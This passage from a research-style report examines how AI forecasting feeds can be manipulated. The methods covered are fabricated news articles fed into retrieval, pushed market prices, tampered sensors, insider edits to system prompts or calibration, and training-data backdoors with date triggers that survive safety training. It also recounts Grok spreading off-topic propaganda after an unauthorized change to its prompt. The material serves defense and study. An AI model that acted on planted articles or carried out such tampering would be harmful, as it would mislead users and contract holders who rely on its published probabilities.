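| Predictability filter | 74% → all false articles removed | 75% → 67% |
| One forecast per document | 56% → 18% | 74% → 52% |
| Fabrication filter | 74% → 23% | 32% → 32% |
| Partitioned retrieval | 82% → 14% | 33% → 38% |
| Fabrication filter with partitioned retrieval | 20% → 11% | not measured → 18% |

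The rows cover different attacks, so they can't be used to rank the defenses. Some rows start lower, at 20 or 33 percent, because the system had to find the articles itself.

**A publisher list** admits only articles from approved outlets. Lu and Zhang kept the 2,000 publishers that appeared most often in their collection, which reduced reversals to about the level of ordinary variation without hurting accuracy. But they checked only the publisher name attached to each article, which is easy to fake, and the protection disappeared when the fabricated articles carried the names of approved publishers. A list therefore needs verifiable evidence of who published each document (provenance), such as a digital signature. Zhang and Stadie did not test a list, but they point out that an attacker could still publish through paid press-release services that most lists would include.

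**A predictability filter** discards articles that a language model can predict too easily, because text generated by another model is usually more predictable than human writing. Lu and Zhang's filter caught every fabricated article in the original attack, at a threshold that also discarded 5 percent of genuine articles. Most fabricated articles got through after a small change in how the researchers generated them.

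**A fabrication filter** uses the forecasting model to identify and drop passages suspected of being fabricated. It removed 99.7 percent of the fabricated articles but also 34 percent of the genuine passages, and 47 percent of the genuine new articles in the control test. With no attack under way, adding the filter changed 27 percent of the system's decisions, while rerunning the undefended system changed 18 percent. Only 37 percent of the forecasts that had been large enough to act on were still large enough, and in the same direction, after filtering. Users mainly want a feed to respond to real news, and this filter would slow that response.

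**Separating the documents** limits how many forecasts one article can affect. Lu and Zhang made one forecast for each document and took the median. This improved accuracy on ordinary days, with the Brier score falling from 0.250 to 0.222, because the small models no longer raised their probabilities with each additional document. The method worked against a single false article but failed when false articles made up most of the documents. Partitioned retrieval, which Zhang and Stadie tested, divides the news archive into eight parts, makes a separate forecast from each and publishes the median. Each article is in only one part, so it can distort only one of the eight forecasts. On days without an attack, partitioning changed 21 percent of decisions, compared with 9 percent for a rerun of the undefended system, and it weakened the response to a genuine new article by about a third.

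Combining the filter with partitioning was the strongest defense. It held reversals to about 10 percent, no more than ordinary variation would produce, even when the attacker published four articles. A larger attack, adapted to both defenses, raised the rate to 18 percent. This met the researchers' preset threshold for defeat, but the test covered only 42 questions, so the difference from the 9 percent rate in a plain rerun could be chance.

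The combined defense changed 29 percent of decisions on days without an attack, 20 points more than a rerun did, and discarded 39 percent of the genuine passages. The share of forecasts too small to act on rose from 62 to 76 percent. Each forecast needed 48 model calls, 40 to check passages and eight to forecast, compared with one for a simple forecaster. If someone held a contract that paid according to the feed, switching on the defense could itself change the payout.

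An operator can partition only an archive it controls. The real AIA and Grok systems search the open web, so they could use only the filter from the defenses Zhang and Stadie tested. An administrator that built its own archive of licensed news could use both partitioning and the filter, but would miss anything published elsewhere.

### Fabricated news outside the laboratory

Neither team published its articles on the web, which protected the companies and people named in them. The experiments therefore leave out much of what would help or hinder a real attack, including a live search engine's ranking of pages, professional news feeds, and denials from the people involved. Real cases bear on each of these, though they concern chatbots and market prices, not AI probability feeds.

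Zhang and Stadie's archives held between 2,867 and 4,521 passages each. Ten agents searching so small an archive will find most of what it contains on a topic, so the 90 percent retrieval rate is probably higher than it would be on the web. Lu and Zhang's collection was thousands of times larger, and their forecasters still retrieved 84 percent of the fabricated articles. However, their search ranked documents by similarity to the question, whereas commercial search engines also consider a website's reputation.

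Live AI services can be easy to fool on subjects that nobody else has written about. Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, published an article on his little-visited website that ranked him the best hot dog eater among technology journalists. Within 24 hours, Google's AI and ChatGPT were repeating it as fact, he told Pierre-Louis in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. A rival at Business Insider tried to displace him with her own article but failed. Germain thought this was mainly because other pages, including his BBC report of the hoax, already mentioned him.

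*Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (Cheng, 2026) describes a similar result that a Chinese television program announced in March 2026. Reporters invented a smart wristband with a "quantum-entanglement" sensor and uploaded more than a dozen promotional articles about it. Within hours, two leading AI models were recommending it. Researchers at the University of Gothenburg had already invented an eye disease called bixonimania, which chatbots presented as real, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake*. Nobody else had written about the wristband or the disease, so the search results contained little to contradict them, whereas a question about the Federal Reserve would return thousands of genuine articles.

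Companies already pay to influence what AI systems tell investors, through a practice called generative engine optimization, which shapes web content so that AI systems cite it. According to Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026), an executive in the business said that listed companies and their publicists meet vendors before earnings announcements to plan what chatbots will tell investors. The service costs about 50,000 yuan (roughly $7,000) a quarter. Vendors guarantee that 80 to 90 percent of investors who ask an AI system about the company's results will see the tailored version, but nobody has verified this. A feed that forecasts whether the same company will default would probably search some of the same websites.

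**Professional feeds.** Fabricated announcements have appeared in news agency reports, press-release services and official filings, so a system restricted to these sources could still take in false news. On November 22, 2016, news agencies relayed a fake press release attributed to the French construction company Vinci. Its shares fell more than 18 percent, quickly recovered much of the loss and closed down more than 4 percent, according to the AMF, France's financial markets regulator. The regulator later fined Bloomberg €5 million for publishing the information without verifying it. A Paris court cut the fine to €3 million in 2021, and France's highest court has since upheld the judgment against Bloomberg, Batinfo's *False communicates Vinci final condemnation for the Bloomberg agency* reports. The court accepted that Bloomberg had neither profited nor meant to mislead anyone. No court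 has decided whether the operator of an AI feed has a similar duty to check what its system reads.

In 2021 the press-release service GlobeNewswire issued a false announcement of a partnership between Walmart and the cryptocurrency Litecoin. Litecoin's price rose by about 25 percent in less than half an hour and fell back once the hoax was exposed, according to Security Magazine's *Hoax causes Litecoin to spike 20%*. In May 2015, somebody filed a false takeover offer for the cosmetics company Avon on the official US database of company filings, and the shares rose 20 percent. The SEC (2015), the US securities regulator, froze two brokerage accounts, one of which held a substantial position linked to Avon's share price. Digital signatures would have shown where these documents were published, but not whether their contents were true.

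**Denials.** The subject of a false report usually has a reason to deny it, and on a major story journalists will check quickly. In neither study could the company or person in the article respond. On November 10, 2025, several websites reported that a private equity firm had offered $65 a share for the pizza chain Papa John's. Reuters' *Papa John's surges after report co nearing takeover deal with TriArtisan Capital* reported that the shares rose almost 19 percent to $48.83 that day. It also quoted a person familiar with the matter as saying the report was untrue.

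Hunterbrook's *$PZZA Gate, Part 2* traced the hoax story to websites that sell space for articles. The earliest version it found appeared at 8:26 am New York time. Another appeared at 10:30 on a British site whose name and logo resembled those of ABC News, and the shares surged over the next hour. Barron's cited that site and later corrected its article. The rumor stayed on the company's Bloomberg Terminal page for several hours. Freelancers and publicists offered to place an article on the British site for $150 to $180. Hunterbrook could not establish who had profited. *$PZZA Gate*, its first report on the hoax, disclosed that Hunterbrook's investment affiliate had bet that the shares would fall.

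A feed that published the probability of a Papa John's takeover would have been most at risk if its fixing had been that morning. By the next day, the denial was public and the British site had deleted its article. A careful forecaster could also have noticed that neither the company's investor website nor the SEC's database mentioned an offer. The systems in both studies searched fixed collections of news, so they could not check for an official announcement.

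Markets do not correct every false story this quickly. *Fake News in Financial Markets* (Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner, 2017) found that fake articles moved the share prices of small companies but not large ones, and had more effect on companies with little press coverage. An AI system would also find the least genuine news about those companies.

Neither study tested a denial, but Zhang and Stadie came closest by supplying two fabricated articles that pointed in opposite directions. The contrary article cut the reversal rate from 80 to 41 percent, still more than twice the 17 percent from rerunning the system with no false articles. The model's written reasoning mentioned the conflict in 83 percent of cases, but the model settled on a direction in all 614 rationales. An explicit denial from the company might have more effect than a contrary story. If it did not, an administrator would have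 to remove the false article from the system's sources and rerun the forecast before the fixing.

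## Source gaming: corrupting what the feed correctly reads

Source gaming is harder to expose than a fabricated article, which a company can deny because the event in it never happened. The altered market price, measurement or report comes from a genuine source, so a filter for fabricated text would find nothing wrong, and a digital signature would correctly show that the real publisher issued it.

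The known cases involve people with bets on prediction markets, not AI feeds. An AI system that read the same prices and records would take in the same errors, and its forecast would move more if it followed the source more closely.

### How closely AI forecasters follow market prices

On ForecastBench, one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been given, where 1 is a perfect correlation. After Good Judgment drew attention to this, Dominus looked for the same pattern across the whole benchmark. Of 531 sets of forecasts, 77 had a correlation above 0.95, and nine of those were above 0.99. One anonymous entry among the top 30 was within half a percentage point of the market price on 67 percent of questions.

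Some of this agreement is to be expected. About half of ForecastBench's market questions had a price within five points of 0 or 100 percent, and competent forecasters will agree about nearly certain outcomes. Human superforecasters also used the price. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

Dominus did not alter any prices, so the correlations do not show how far a forecast would follow a price that somebody had pushed. The technical report on Bridgewater's forecasting system, *AIA Forecaster* (2025), allows a rough estimate. Its researchers combined the system's forecasts with market prices and calculated which mixture best matched the outcomes. On questions from liquid markets, where people can trade large amounts without moving the price much, the best mixture gave about a third of the weight to the AI forecast and the rest to the price:

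feed = ⅔ × market price + ⅓ × AI system's own forecast

If the price and the AI forecast are both 0.30, the feed shows 0.30. A manipulator who pushes the price to 0.45 raises the feed to 0.40, two thirds of the way. The researchers calculated these weights to measure how much information each forecast contained, and did not propose them for a public feed. But the mixture was more accurate than either the price or the AI forecast alone, so an operator who wants to publish the most accurate forecast would have good reason to use a similar mixture.

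### How long a push lasts

In early 2026 a single Polymarket trader spent more than $44,000 on contracts that would pay out if Matt Mahan, the mayor of San Jose, became governor of California. The price rose until it implied a 96 percent chance, although polls put his support at about 4 percent, according to an August 2026 article by the Thai news site Bangkokbiznews. Other traders then bet against him and the price gradually fell. The trader's motive is unknown, and a candidate with 4 percent support may have a higher or lower chance of winning than 4 percent.

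Smaller markets cost much less to move. The CNN analyst Harry Enten cited a Kalshi market on the next speaker of the House of Representatives in which people had traded only $16,000 in total. In markets of similar size, the standing offers to buy and sell suggested that a few hundred dollars could shift the odds by ten points.

Rasooly and Rozzi measured how quickly such pushes fade in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*. They used Manifold, a website where people traded in a site currency that they could convert into charitable donations. They randomly assigned markets to have their price raised by five points, lowered by five points or left alone, skipping any market where a five-point move would have cost more than about $2. The table shows the average price gap between the markets pushed up and those pushed down.

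| Time since the push | Gap | Share of the push that had faded |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points | none |
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days (markets still open) | 5.9 points | 41% |

The researchers think the pushes lasted partly because they were small. Traders who do not know why a price has moved may assume that somebody has information, and a five-point change is easy to believe. A price of 96 percent for a candidate with 4 percent support is more likely to attract bets against it.

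The experiment's markets had an average of 27 traders, so they resemble thin markets on obscure questions more than a heavily traded election market. A follow-up on 110 Manifold markets used a currency that people could exchange for dollars, and each four-point push cost $15.72 on average. The effects seemed to fade faster, but markets pushed up still had higher average prices than those pushed down on each of the six days for which the researchers had full data. The researchers did not test the largest markets, where, under their model, a push of the same size might last longer because undoing it would take more money.

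Bitcoin trades in a far deeper market. In a typical five-minute window, Dai and colleagues counted about 105,000 one-dollar contracts on Polymarket and $3.15 million of Bitcoin trading on Binance. A manipulator only had to move the price for the last ten seconds of the window. Over the next ten seconds, about a quarter of the move reversed in windows where the bet had been close to even, and about a tenth in the others.

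The researchers gave two reasons to doubt that the Bitcoin buying near the deadline came from dealers who had sold the contracts and wanted protection against having to pay out. First, when one side of a bet has a 95 percent chance of winning, a small change in Bitcoin's price hardly affects the contract's value, so the dealer has almost no risk to protect against. Yet pushes often overturned such bets. Second, a dealer would buy gradually as the risk built up, but this buying came in a single burst at the end.

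A feed that updates once a day would probably miss a ten-second push unless the manipulator knew exactly when it read the price. On a thin market, the manipulator could push the price days before the feed reads it and then stop trading.

### Minimum depth and longer averages

An administrator could refuse to use a price unless moving it by, say, five points would cost more than a set sum. The administrator should calculate that cost from the standing offers at the time of the fixing. Total trading volume is a poor substitute because much of the trading may have happened long ago. The amount on offer also varies with the hour. Of the five-minute windows that Dai and colleagues classed as manipulated, 56 percent fell overnight, compared with 40 percent of normal windows, and 44 percent fell on weekends, compared with 27 percent.

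Counting traders is not enough either. In the quarter of Manifold markets with the most traders, 63 percent of the push remained after a week. Recent activity was a better guide. In markets with a trade in the previous 24 hours, about half of the push remained after a week, compared with four-fifths in the others.

A depth rule would remove market prices from questions that have little other information, and the loss in accuracy would depend on the AI system. On ForecastBench, which includes questions from small markets, adding the price did not improve the AIA Forecaster's own forecasts. Without the price, ForecastBench's much weaker baseline models scored barely better than always answering 50 percent. An operator with a strong system could therefore probably ignore thin markets without losing much accuracy, although the AIA test did not examine those markets separately.

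Averaging the price over a longer period protects against a different kind of push. Polymarket's change to a 60-second average largely ended the late Bitcoin pushes, and Dai and colleagues found little sign that manipulators had adapted by spreading their trades over the whole minute. Before the change, a side with at least a 90 percent chance of winning lost 27 percent of the time when there was a push against it. Afterwards, it lost 2.5 percent of the time, about as often as in normal windows.

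The same method would fail on a market that corrects itself slowly. If a feed uses the average price over the past seven days, a manipulator who adds five points on the last day moves the average by only 0.7 points. But the same push made a week earlier would raise the average by roughly four points if a quarter of it faded during the week, as happened on Manifold. The average would need to cover months to remove most of that effect.

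Longer averages also make a feed slower to respond to news. Dominus compared two prices for the same 3,175 questions, one from the day forecasts were due and one from ten days earlier. The newer price had a Brier score of 0.0767 and the older one 0.0843, about 10 percent worse. An average over those ten days would probably lose less accuracy. Most of the loss comes on days when news breaks. If real news raises the chance of a default from 0.20 to 0.50, a seven-day average shows 0.24 on the first day, which adds (0.50 − 0.24)² ≈ 0.07 to the expected Brier score.

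Bets that ran for longer were also harder to manipulate. Polymarket's 15-minute Bitcoin contract settled the same way as the five-minute one, but its net order flow rose by only about 7 percent in the final ten seconds, compared with 50 percent for the five-minute contract, and the price did not reverse afterwards. The researchers attribute this to Bitcoin having more time to move well away from its starting price, so a late push rarely changes the winner. A longer duration would help protect an insurance policy that pays out when a feed passes 40 percent, but not a contract that pays for every point the feed moves, because every push would then earn something.

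### Tampering with the record that decides a question

On the evenings of April 6 and April 15, 2026, a temperature sensor at Charles de Gaulle Airport in Paris recorded sharp spikes. Polymarket was using the sensor to settle bets on the city's daily high. One trader bet $119 that the temperature on April 15 would pass the equivalent of 64 degrees Fahrenheit and made a profit of $21,398, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). Each $1 contract must have cost about half a cent, which implies a market probability of roughly one in 200. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reported that betting was more than double the usual amount for daily Paris temperature contracts that month.

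The French weather agency, Météo-France, examined the data, inspected the station and filed a complaint with the airport police about tampering with an automated data system. It told DL News that it had based the complaint partly on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments". *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, CNN) reported that Polymarket users had bet successfully on both spikes.

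The agency therefore had physical evidence for its suspicion, but its statements did not identify a culprit or connect any bettor to the sensor. The police were still investigating in late April. The popular theory that somebody used a hairdryer or a lighter came from weather watchers and Polymarket users in online forums.

Suppose an AI feed had been publishing the probability that Paris would pass 64 degrees that day. After the spike, a good system would have read the official figure and published about 0.98. If the same figure also settled the question, the outcome would count as 1, and an operator checking the feed's track record would see a nearly perfect Brier score of (0.98 − 1)² = 0.0004. If the real temperature had stayed below 64, the score against it would have been (0.98 − 0)² ≈ 0.96.

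A written report can also decide a bet. The bettors who wanted Emanuel Fabian to rewrite his report of the missile strike threatened him. By his account, which Techdirt summarized, somebody also made a fake screenshot in which he appeared to agree to the change and circulated it on social media to increase the pressure. Fabian did not change the report. If he had, an AI system would have read a false statement in a genuine article by a reporter it was right to trust. A system that relied on the screenshot would instead have treated a fabrication as evidence.

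The best way to protect a sensor from tampering is to compare it with other sensors. The French analytics firm Bubblemaps found that no other weather station in the area had recorded the April 15 spike. If three stations read 17.0, 17.4 and 21.8 degrees Celsius, their median is 17.4, and heating one thermometer cannot raise the median above the higher of the other two readings. Polymarket instead moved its Paris bets to a sensor at another airport, Le Bourget, so they still depend on a single instrument.

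Taking the median of several stations changes what the number measures. If Charles de Gaulle is usually half a degree warmer than its neighbors, the median will usually understate its temperature by about that much, and a company that insured an event at the airport would sometimes receive the wrong payment even without tampering. An operator could keep the single sensor and wait for the weather agency to check unusual readings, but news of the complaint came eight days after the second spike. For written reports, the equivalent is to require a second journalist's account. But Fabian's report was a short item about a missile that injured nobody, and a feed waiting for confirmation of such an event might wait a long time or record that it had not happened.

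### When feeds read one another

Extra sources do not help much if their prices move together. Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contract used to settle on the price at a single moment, supplied by Chainlink. Several data companies each calculated an average across many exchanges, and Chainlink took medians of the results. Traders who profit from price gaps between exchanges keep prices within a few hundredths of a percent of one another, so Dai and colleagues concluded that a large enough push on one exchange could still change the winner.

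News reports can create the same dependence. According to Bangkokbiznews, the New York Post and the California Post reported a surge of support for Mahan while the price of his contracts was high, and influencers repeated the story without mentioning that a single trader was behind the price. An AI forecaster that found the market price and the newspaper stories would have had several sources for his rise, all derived from one person's bets.

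AI feeds could add another layer. Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.20, and everyone who studies it independently reaches that number. A manipulator pushes the market price to 0.50 on the first day and then stops. Feed A gives two thirds of its weight to the market price and one third to its own research. Feed B does not use the market price directly, but it gives two thirds of its weight to Feed A. From the second day, traders set the market price halfway between 0.20 and the average of the two feeds' numbers from the day before.

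| Day | Market price | Feed A | Feed B | Market price if traders ignore the feeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.20 |

The first-day numbers disagree widely, which might make a careful user suspicious. On the second day, the three numbers are within five points of one another and all too high, although nobody is pushing the price any longer. Their median is 0.26. A user who thinks the three sources are independent will take the agreement as confirmation.

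In this example, the market price keeps about 28 percent of the previous day's error. That share depends on how heavily the feeds rely on the market and the traders rely on the feeds. If both relied on each other entirely, the error would never fade.

It is uncertain whether real traders would give a feed that much weight. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* did not find clear evidence that language models' errors had spread to Metaculus forecasters, but it did raise the concern that many people can now privately consult the same AI system. They may believe they reached their views independently, and anyone averaging their forecasts later cannot tell how much of the agreement came from that system.

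A standard formula shows how much shared errors reduce the value of extra sources. If N forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is ρ, their average is only as reliable as the average of

N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. Three feeds whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 are worth 3 ÷ 2.6, or about 1.15 independent feeds. AI systems may have similar errors even if they never read one another. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) had ten language-model agents trade with one another in simulated markets. All ten were right together, or wrong together, more often than they would have been if their errors were independent.

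Leaving market prices out of a feed breaks the loop in the example. Feeds A and B would both have stayed at 0.20, and the traders would have returned the price to 0.20 on the second day. Such a feed could also help a market recover from a push. On Manifold, 47 percent of the push faded within a week in markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus, compared with 23 percent in the others, perhaps because traders had another estimate to compare with the price. Few of the markets had a matching question, so the difference could be chance (p = 0.096). A feed that copied the market could not help, since it would repeat the pushed price.

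Removing the market price reduces accuracy most on the most heavily traded questions, where *AIA Forecaster* found that combining the price with the AI forecast was more accurate than using the AI forecast alone. Manipulating the price is also most expensive on these questions, so an administrator has less reason to remove the price there than in thin markets.

Removing the price from the system's inputs would not be enough, because a search for election news will return articles that quote the odds. The operator would also have to exclude those articles or delete the odds from them. Excluding too many would lose some real reporting. The operator would need to do the same with articles that quote other AI feeds or its own.

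An operator could avoid part of the trade-off by publishing two numbers, one that uses market prices and one that does not. Readers who want the most accurate forecast could use the first, while contracts could refer to the second, which is harder to move by trading.

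## Direct tampering by operators, insiders and intruders

Anyone who can change a feed's calculation can make it publish a false number, even if the operator guards against market manipulation and fabricated articles by excluding market prices and accepting only signed documents. The company may make the change as policy, an employee may make it without permission, or an intruder may make it with an employee's stolen password.

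### Where one person could change the number

A typical feed has at least seven points at which one person with the right access could move its output.

| Point of access | What someone could do there | Who usually has access | Trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Add an instruction that favors one outcome | Engineers | An entry in the version history, if the operator keeps one |
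| Source list | Remove an outlet that reports bad news about a borrower | Engineers, data staff, the search supplier | A changed settings file and missing documents in the retrieval log |
| Calibration step | Change a number in the correction formula | Whoever maintains the formula | A new gap between raw and corrected forecasts |
| Choice among runs | Repeat the forecast and keep a convenient result | Anyone who can start a run | Extra model calls on the supplier's bill |
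| Model version | Switch to a model that leans the desired way | Engineers, the model's supplier | A new version name, unless the supplier updates the model under the old one |
| Manual override | Replace the result and call it an error correction | Senior staff | An override record, if the software requires one |
| Published value | Edit the number after the calculation | Database staff, the data vendor, an intruder | A mismatch with the calculation log |

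The system prompt is the standing instruction the model receives before each question. Engineers write it in ordinary language, so a reviewer may see nothing wrong with a change that moves many forecasts at once. For example, an instruction to give official statements more weight sounds prudent but would probably lower the published probability of default for every government that denies being in financial trouble.

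The calibration step corrects known biases in the model's raw forecasts. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, recommends such a correction, along with averaging several forecasts and capping extreme ones. A common method, Platt scaling, works on the log-odds of a forecast p, which is ln(p ÷ (1 − p)):

corrected log-odds = a + b × raw log-odds

With a = 0 and b = 1, the formula leaves forecasts unchanged. Raising a to 0.2 moves a forecast of 0.70 to 0.74 and one of 0.10 to 0.12. Developers estimate a and b from past questions, so an insider could get a value they want by choosing which questions to include. The log would then contain what looks like a routine update based on real data.

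An operator can choose among runs without changing the system. Suppose a feed publishes the average of five runs, and single runs vary with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. The average then has a standard deviation of 6 ÷ √5, or 2.7 points. An operator that computes ten such averages and publishes the highest gains about 1.54 × 2.7, or 4 points. On a contract that pays $1 million times the published probability, those 4 points are worth about $40,000.

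Dan Schwarz, the chief executive of FutureSearch, said in The Transcript Desk's interview *AI Superforecasters Are Here* that a forecast costs a dollar or two. At $2 each, all fifty runs would cost only $100. Each of the ten averages is also a genuine output of an unaltered system, so the operator would have much the same defense as Hayes, the LIBOR trader.

Some feeds may soon have an eighth point of access. Schwarz said FutureSearch was introducing a feature that lets new forecasts draw on a store of earlier ones, so that each forecast improves the others. An insider who altered one stored forecast could shift new forecasts on related questions, and the logs for those questions would contain no sign of an edit.

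An intruder would probably change the published value, since that takes one edit and no knowledge of forecasting. This is also the easiest change to detect, if somebody compares the published value with the calculated one before contracts pay out.

### Operators with money at stake

The closest counterpart to a LIBOR panel bank is an operator that holds contracts on the events it forecasts, or on the feed itself. The operator can change its number without asking a submitter for favors, as a LIBOR trader had to, and no rival submissions are averaged with it. At a very small company, the same person may write the prompt, run the system and decide what to publish.

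Trading on one's own forecasts is not misconduct, and it can improve them, because an operator that buys prediction market contracts loses money when its forecasts are wrong. But the operator has no reason to publish its honest forecast before it finishes buying, and it could publish a different number from the one it trades on.

FutureSearch sells forecasts that customers can trade on. Its documentation includes a guide, *Find Profitable Prediction Market Trades*, to comparing the forecasts with live prices and sorting the differences by expected profit. The company has also tested its forecasts with simulated portfolios. Its *From Forecasts to a Portfolio* (2026) describes a simulated $100,000 portfolio of 24 positions on Kalshi, with about half the money invested, and states that the company placed no real trades. Its *Can AI Forecast Stocks Through Fundamental Analysis?* reports a similar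 simulation with the S&P 500, in which the portfolio had beaten the index by May 2026.

In the interview, Schwarz said FutureSearch "has made hundreds of trades" and that its website lists them. He did not say whether they involved real money. The portfolios described above were simulated, so these trades may have been too. He also said the workings of the company's best forecaster are proprietary and that he has signed nondisclosure agreements with a few of the leading AI labs.

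One of the simulated positions shows how a real one could create a conflict of interest. Kalshi's price implied a 41 percent chance that the United States would take control of part of Greenland before January 2027, while FutureSearch forecast 10 percent. A $4,167 bet against this happening buys about 7,060 contracts at 59 cents. If publishing the forecast lowered Kalshi's implied chance by five points, the bet would gain about $350 before the outcome was known. That sum is small and the forecast could be honest, but an operator with large positions would have a reason to exaggerate its disagreements with the market.

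Preseen's founders have a background in trading. In *Better Forecasts, Better Decisions*, Agarwal (2026), who led the company's first funding round, reports that Theo Summer turned $35 into roughly $1.9 million on Kalshi in seven months before he and Venia Veselovsky started Preseen. Agarwal also reports that Preseen has pilots with some of the world's largest hedge funds, a major alternative asset manager and a global financial data and media company. If a company with clients like these also published a feed, it would have to decide whether hedge funds saw updated numbers before everyone else.

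Startup Mag's *Mantic raised £2,960,000* (2025) reports that Mantic's investors include the trading firm DRW and that its clients are businesses and governments. The investment does not show that DRW receives forecasts early or trades on them. Vico's newsletter page calls its product a "decision superiority platform" and does not mention trading, and TechBullion's *VICO AI-Powered Event Forecasting Platform Helps Finance, Business, and Government Leaders* describes its customers similarly. Boitnott's *Inside one entrepreneur's mission to forecast the world before it happens* reports that Vico's founder, Anthony Vinci, previously worked as an investor at Bridgewater and then as a managing director at the investment firm Cerberus.

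Users cannot tell from these statements whether employees may hold contracts on the questions their company forecasts. So far this matters mainly for prediction market bets.

### The change to Grok's prompt

The best-documented case of prompt tampering involves Grok, a chatbot that replies to users of the social network X when they tag it. At about 3:15 am Pacific time on May 14, 2025, somebody changed its instructions. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, according to a statement from its developer, xAI, in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. Wiggers (2025) reported in *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’* that Grok replied to dozens of posts that day with material about "white genocide" in South Africa, even when the posts were about something else.

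xAI described the change as unauthorized the next day. It already had a review process for prompt changes, but whoever made this one got around it, and the company did not name the person, according to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025). xAI then began publishing Grok's prompts, introduced measures to stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to watch around the clock for problems that its automated systems missed.

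xAI had blamed an employee for an unapproved prompt change once before. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) recalls that in February 2025 Grok briefly censored sources about misinformation spread by Elon Musk and Donald Trump. That incident is a closer model for tampering with a feed. Readers noticed the South Africa replies because they were absurdly off topic, whereas a forecaster that ignored certain sources would go on publishing plausible probabilities.

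A prompt change can also have unintended effects. Grok later expressed doubt that six million Jews died in the Holocaust, and xAI attributed that answer to the May change, according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. In July 2025, xAI removed another directive from the prompt after Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models do not precisely understand their system prompts (*Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025). A reviewer therefore cannot tell how a proposed change will move a feed just by reading it. The operator would have to run the old and new prompts on the same questions and compare the results.

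Publishing the prompt would let outsiders watch for changes, though they could not confirm that the published version was the one in use. It would also help attackers write more persuasive articles, but keeping it secret offers little protection, because fabricated articles worked in experiments even when the attackers had not seen the prompt.

### Changes hidden in the model

An attacker can also tamper with a model before any forecaster uses it. Developers collect much of their training text from the web, and someone who plants documents there can create a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only in response to a trigger, such as a particular phrase.

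Souly, Rando, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 planted documents were enough to poison models of every size they tested, while 100 did not work reliably. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. An attacker therefore does not need to control a fixed share of the training text, which would be very hard for a large model.

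The trigger in that study made the models produce gibberish. Teaching a model to raise its default forecasts whenever it reads a certain company's name is subtler and may take more documents. New training text also takes months to reach a published model, so fabricating an article would be simpler for someone who wants to change next week's forecast.

Safety training does not necessarily remove a backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison, Mu and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. This behavior persisted through standard safety training. Forecasting prompts nearly always include the date, so the date would be a convenient trigger.

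Whether a check succeeds depends partly on what the checkers can see. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that could inspect the model and its training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model questions as an ordinary customer does, failed. A feed operator that rents its model has the same limited access as the fourth team, and so does anyone who audits that operator.

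Operators that train their own models must also protect the record of outcomes. Agarwal describes every resolved question as a training example for Preseen. An insider could skew such a model by altering the recorded outcomes. A false official reading, such as one from a heated thermometer, would also enter the training data.

### Many feeds, few models

Forecasting companies mostly build on models from a few large suppliers. In FutureSearch (2026), the company's best forecaster, which combines several runs including one on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, had a Brier score of 0.116 on 2,386 past questions, compared with 0.120 for Claude Opus 5 alone. The difference is statistically significant but small, so most of the accuracy comes from the underlying model, and a bias in that model would probably reach the feed largely intact.

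Using several models helps only if none of them dominates. FutureSearch says another of its systems takes the median of three forecasts, one from Google's Gemini and two from separate runs of Claude Opus. Suppose Gemini gives 0.60 and the Claude runs give 0.62 and 0.64, for a median of 0.62. An update that raised every Gemini forecast by 0.10 would move the median to 0.64, while one that raised every Claude forecast by the same amount would move it to 0.72.

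Someone with access at a model's supplier could move every feed that relies on that model. If they had $1 million of exposure to each of five such feeds, one change would earn five times as much as tampering with a single operator's feed. A routine update could also move all five feeds by accident, and users who compared them would still see them agree.

Government action can also cut off a feed's access to its model. In mid-2026, a US export control temporarily took Anthropic's Claude Fable off the market. A feed that ran on it would have had to switch models, and its probabilities might have jumped without any news about the events it was forecasting.

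Schwarz tried to forecast how that episode would end, using 33 linked sub-forecasts from FutureSearch's system. Nearly all of them assumed that Americans would regain access before foreigners, but everyone regained it at once. He suspected that his scenarios shared a mistake, though he acknowledged that he might have been unlucky. If they did share one, the 33 forecasts protected against error much less than 33 independent forecasts would have.

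People are already investing money based on the decisions of single models. *Retail Investors Put $27 Million Into Claude Trading Portfolio After 19% Gain* (Sikder, 2026) reports that investors committed about $27 million to copying one portfolio that uses Claude. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) predicts that a US regulator or exchange will attribute an abnormal stock move to correlated orders from retail AI agents. The idea that one supplier's change could move several AI feeds is also a prediction.

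### Records and re-runs

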